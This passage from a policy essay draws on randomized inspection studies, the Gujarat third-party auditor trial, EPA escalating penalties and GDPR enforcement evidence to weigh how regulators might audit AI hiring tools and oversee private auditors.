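Levine told a congressional committee in 2012 that the team had analysed the inspections the way scientists analyse a clinical trial. The agency had chosen firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it chose from, so they chose comparison firms by industry, region and size. In a review, the US Department of Labor therefore classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate", though it was reassured that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

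A firm might improve because it has to correct a violation, because the inspector tells it something new, or because the visit makes managers think about safety. The study can't separate these explanations or measure whether the threat of inspection changed firms that nobody visited. If AI audits worked the same way, the German agency's 71 audits a year would mainly improve the 71 systems it examined, which is another reason to pick widely used ones.

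### Choosing whom to inspect

More inspections do not always improve compliance much. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution control board in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had too few inspectors for its many factories. According to the research centre J-PAL, they randomly assigned 481 of 960 plants to receive extra inspections. Each of the 481 received at least one inspection a year, and about three on average. This more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly.

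The extra inspections were assigned at random, and they found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the board planned itself. Duflo and colleagues used the trial to model how the board chose which plants to inspect. When it could choose, the board visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the model, an inspection the board assigned cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

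This result seems to conflict with California's, where random inspections worked. A likely reason is that the Californian agency chose firms at random only within dangerous industries, and those firms may not have seen an inspector for years. Gujarat's plants already knew the inspectors, and the board kept its harshest penalties for extreme pollution, so one more visit to an average plant changed little.

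An AI authority will at first be worse than Gujarat's board at choosing what to inspect. The board had years of readings to guide it, and the researchers still described its information as poor. A new authority will have complaints and perhaps a register of systems. Suppose that a chosen audit nonetheless achieved three times as much as a random one. If the German agency picked 20 of its 71 audits at random, to estimate how many systems break the rules, it would lose about 19% of the improvement it could have achieved by choosing all 71. The loss would probably be smaller in the first year, and the agency would learn from the random audits which kinds of tool to target later.

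### Fear of escalation

American air pollution law offers a test of penalties that rise with each offence. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can label a plant with serious or repeated violations a "high priority violator". The plant then faces more inspections, higher fines and fixed deadlines until it has resolved every outstanding violation. One Texas oil refinery received the label in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. The fine for its next minor release was doubled, and it lost the label in 2013 after making two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

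In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated this system's effects using more than 2.3 million quarterly records of industrial plants rather than an experiment. They worked out how much plants would spend to avoid fines, inspections and the label, then simulated how the same plants would respond to other penalties.

| Simulated policy | Average fine per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter | Plants with the label |
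|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating fines, as the EPA applied them | $320 | $1.53 million | 1.4% |
| Equal fines for all violators, with the same total in fines | $320 | $4.04 million | 30.8% |
| Equal fines for all violators, with the same damage | $1,980 | $1.53 million | 2.8% |
| Escalating fines, doubled for plants with the label | $360 | $1.48 million | 1.0% |
| Fines equal to the extra damage | $55,240 | $1.32 million | 1.7% |

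Without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164%, or fines would have to rise by 519% to prevent this. Escalation works in the model because a plant can avoid years of costly scrutiny by investing once. Doubling the top fines would reduce damage by only about 3%, so a legislature that already has a working escalation system would gain little from raising them. Setting fines equal to the damage would reduce it by 14%, but the average fine would be 173 times as high, which few regulators could defend politically.

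The simulation assumes that plants correctly predict what the regulator will do, and Blundell and colleagues lacked detailed pollution data for most plants. Inspection frequency is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to AI. In the model, a plant could expect an inspection about every two years and eight months, while an AI system in Germany might wait 70 years. Like the theory, the study therefore supports escalating penalties mainly against providers the authority has already caught.

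### Whether a fine deters other companies

Large data protection fines make headlines, but evidence of their effects on companies that the authority never investigated is thin. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Lukic, Skiera and Miller, 2024) compared websites covered by the law with websites outside it, and estimated that the GDPR reduced the number of trackers per site by about four. A stricter comparison, of EU users on EU sites with American users on non-EU sites, put the reduction at about three.

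That estimate combines the effect of the law with the effect of its enforcement. Goethe University Frankfurt, where two of the researchers work, says in its summary only that fines "might have played a role". Tracking also increased on both groups of sites, though by less where the GDPR applied. Fewer trackers may not mean less tracking, because the law may have left the market to fewer and larger companies, as *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) points out.

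*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) looks at one fine, the €50 million that France's data protection authority, the CNIL, imposed on Google in January 2019. The decline in website visits was largest around that time. But visits had been falling since the GDPR took effect, and the study concludes that it can't isolate the effect of the fine. Visits also measure users' behavior, so they don't show whether companies changed anything.

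Comparisons between countries fit deterrence better. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* describes research that classed only Germany and Spain as strong enforcers. Brazil, India and Singapore have comparable laws, but tracking there was much closer to the level in countries with weaker laws. Germany and Spain differ from those countries in many other ways, so this is only a correlation. A CNIL official told MLex, a news service on regulation, that fines had clearly changed the behaviour of large platforms. The official is in a good position to see such a change but also has an interest in reporting one.

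Even a sound result might not apply to hiring tools. CNIL (2025) warns against generalising from online advertising, where the GDPR has unusually strong effects because the business depends on personal data. It is plausible but not established that one large fine would lead other providers of hiring tools to comply.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Private auditors could examine many more AI systems than public staff can, but this helps only if their reports are honest. Gujarat has tested private auditing too. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, they could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify anyone who filed a false report.

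In practice, a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently skipped at least part of the measuring. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half of them, the researchers made four changes:

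- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more.

At plants under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of pollution readings as within the legal limit, while independent checks found that only 56% were. The four changes cut this gap by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution under the new rules, where they had no client to please, so their incentives mattered more than their skill or character.

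Pollution then fell at the plants with honest audits, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the dirtiest plants had the most reason to fear the board's penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

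The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues caution that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the engineering colleges started to collude with the auditors. About three in ten plants filed no audit, with or without the reform, and better auditors do nothing about companies that stay out of the system, as New York City has also found.

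An AI authority would need far fewer staff if private auditors did the audits. To audit 500 of 5,000 systems a year itself, it would need 125 posts. If it only repeated the main tests in a fifth of the private audits, spending 100 hours on each, it would need about six. At the German government's rate for senior staff, the 500 audits would cost €13.5 million a year, or €2,700 for each of the 5,000 systems if all providers paid into the fund. Private auditors would probably charge more.

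Regulators can also watch auditors more easily than providers. Only 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat trial's first year. An auditor who does ten audits a year, each with a 20% chance of a repeat test, has an 89% chance of facing at least one, whereas a provider under the German plan has a 1.4% chance of an audit.

In the EU, by contrast, providers pay the notified bodies that assess them. If the Commission extended that arrangement to hiring tools, it would recreate the relationship that produced false reports in Gujarat, although national authorities monitor notified bodies.

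### A proposal for private auditors of advanced AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes private auditors for the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The auditors would see confidential information, check the companies' claims about safety and security, and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. A regulator of hiring tools, which the plan does not cover, would face the same questions about trust.

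Its main technical idea is a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can judge little more than a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends that all developers of advanced AI start there. Level 2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to see more confidential information and assess the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

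Such a scale would help a public authority decide how much of an audit to repeat. A report that relies on the provider's own test results is little evidence of whether the tool is fair, so the authority could give more weight to a report whose auditor ran the tests.

The proposal also includes an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The new body would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. The table compares these safeguards with the Gujarat trial.

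| Question | Gujarat's old rules | Gujarat trial | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, by lot | Not settled, but standard terms should stop companies shopping for a lenient one |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund, at a flat rate | Alternatives to payment by the company need urgent study |
| Who checks the auditor? | The board, in theory | Engineering colleges, in 20% of cases | An oversight body |
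| What does a bad auditor risk? | Losing its certificate | Lower pay, and its certificate | Losing its accreditation |
| How do auditors stay independent? | A limit of three years per plant | Random assignment | Disclosure of financial ties; waiting periods for staff who change sides |

Most of the safeguards the proposal describes in detail resemble ones Gujarat already had when its auditors were filing false reports. The proposal says least about who chooses the auditor and who pays, which are among the things the trial changed. An active oversight body could still do much better than Gujarat's board, which hardly read the audits because it assumed they were wrong. But American listed companies still hire their own auditors under the board the proposal takes as its model, so oversight alone leaves auditors dependent on the companies they audit for future work.

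Changing only how auditors are paid would probably disappoint too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform depend on each other. If a central fund pays but the company still chooses its auditor, auditors can still win work through a reputation for leniency. If auditors are assigned by lot but the fee doesn't cover the cost of testing, they will cut corners.

Assigning auditors at random is harder for advanced AI than for factories, because few organisations have the skills and each audit involves valuable secrets. The oversight body could draw at random from a shortlist of qualified auditors. Full random assignment would suit hiring tools better, since far more people can run a paired test of job applications than can examine the largest models.

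The proposal's contributors include staff of organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from it. Their potential gain doesn't justify dismissing the plan, but it is a reason to settle who pays before the market grows and comes to depend on the current arrangement.

### Objections to delegation

Private auditors would recruit from the same small pool of specialists as public authorities, and could pay more. An authority might then lose the people who can judge the quality of an audit. Private firms may also enlarge the pool by attracting people who would never join the civil service. Either way, the authority would have to protect its posts for repeat tests, because without those tests it would return to Gujarat's old rules. The tests would also keep its staff in practice.

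A private auditor can't compel answers, but if the law required the audit, the auditor could report a refusal to the authority, which would then use its own powers. Reported refusals would also help the authority choose its cases. Auditors would need protection from losing future work when they report a client, and assigning them to clients at random provides it.

Critics might also say that delegation hands public decisions to private firms. An auditor who decides how large a gap between age groups is acceptable is in effect making law. *Frontier AI Auditing* answers that the government should approve the standards, which works if the standards are specific. Gujarat's auditors had little to interpret because each pollutant had a numerical limit. The AI Act has no such number for age bias. Until an authority or a court sets one, private auditors could report their measurements and let public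 officials decide whether the gap is acceptable.

A clean audit report may give a provider a defence it doesn't deserve. If the auditor missed bias in the system, the provider will cite the report when the authority investigates. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and the many faults in New York's published audits suggest that this worry is justified. The law could state that a private audit never prevents a public one, but a court reviewing a fine would probably still treat the report as evidence of good faith.

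Small providers would object to the cost. A fee of €2,700 a year is modest for a company with €40 million in turnover but not for a start-up with two customers. The fund could charge by turnover or by the number of applicants a tool assesses, as long as the auditor receives the same fee for every provider.

### How far the results carry over to AI

Pollution audits are easier to check than bias audits. In Gujarat, engineering colleges checked auditors' readings by measuring the same substances at the same outlets with the same methods, typically ten days later. If the two readings differed widely, the auditor had probably cheated or been careless. But two honest auditors of a hiring tool might disagree because they used different samples or different measures of fairness. A bonus for agreeing with the repeat test would then reward luck. To avoid this, the authority would have to specify the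 sample and the fairness measure in advance.

The drawback of a fixed test is that auditors will look only for what it covers. The Gujarat reform got auditors to report honestly on a set list of pollutants. A hiring tool might pass a standard test for age bias and still mark down applicants who took time off to care for a relative.

Software also changes faster than factory equipment. A safer machine in a Californian workshop probably stayed safe for years, which may be why the effect of an inspection lasted, whereas a provider can retrain its ranking model the week after an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that findings should lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, and that a new release or a serious incident should trigger a new review. An auditor could retest a hiring tool every month with the same paired applications, which would take little work once the program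 exists.

Companies can also prepare for a visit. Plants in Gujarat knew their audit dates and could run their filters on those days. Software is even easier to swap out before a visit, which strengthens the case for unannounced tests.

The Californian study had injury data from insurers, which did not depend on employers' safety logs. AI authorities have no obvious equivalent. Payroll records could show the ages of the people employers hired, but not who applied or whom the tool rejected. An authority that relies on providers' logs could easily mistake better record-keeping for worse behaviour, or a lack of records for success.

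Because of these differences, the effects on AI would probably be smaller than in Gujarat or harder to detect. A regulator could check by letting half of a group of companies choose their own auditors, assigning auditors to the other half at random, and repeating every test. If 29% of the audits in the first half wrongly passed a tool and 6% in the second, roughly the rates in Gujarat, the trial would need about 39 audits in each half, by the formula used earlier for bias tests. At 100 hours each, the repeat tests would take about five posts for a year. If assignment lowered the rate only to 17%, the trial would need about 189 audits in each half.

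The AI Act doesn't require outside audits of hiring tools, so a European authority would need volunteers or a change in the law to run a trial. New York City already requires a yearly audit by an outside firm, and could start a trial sooner if its rules let the agency assign the auditor.
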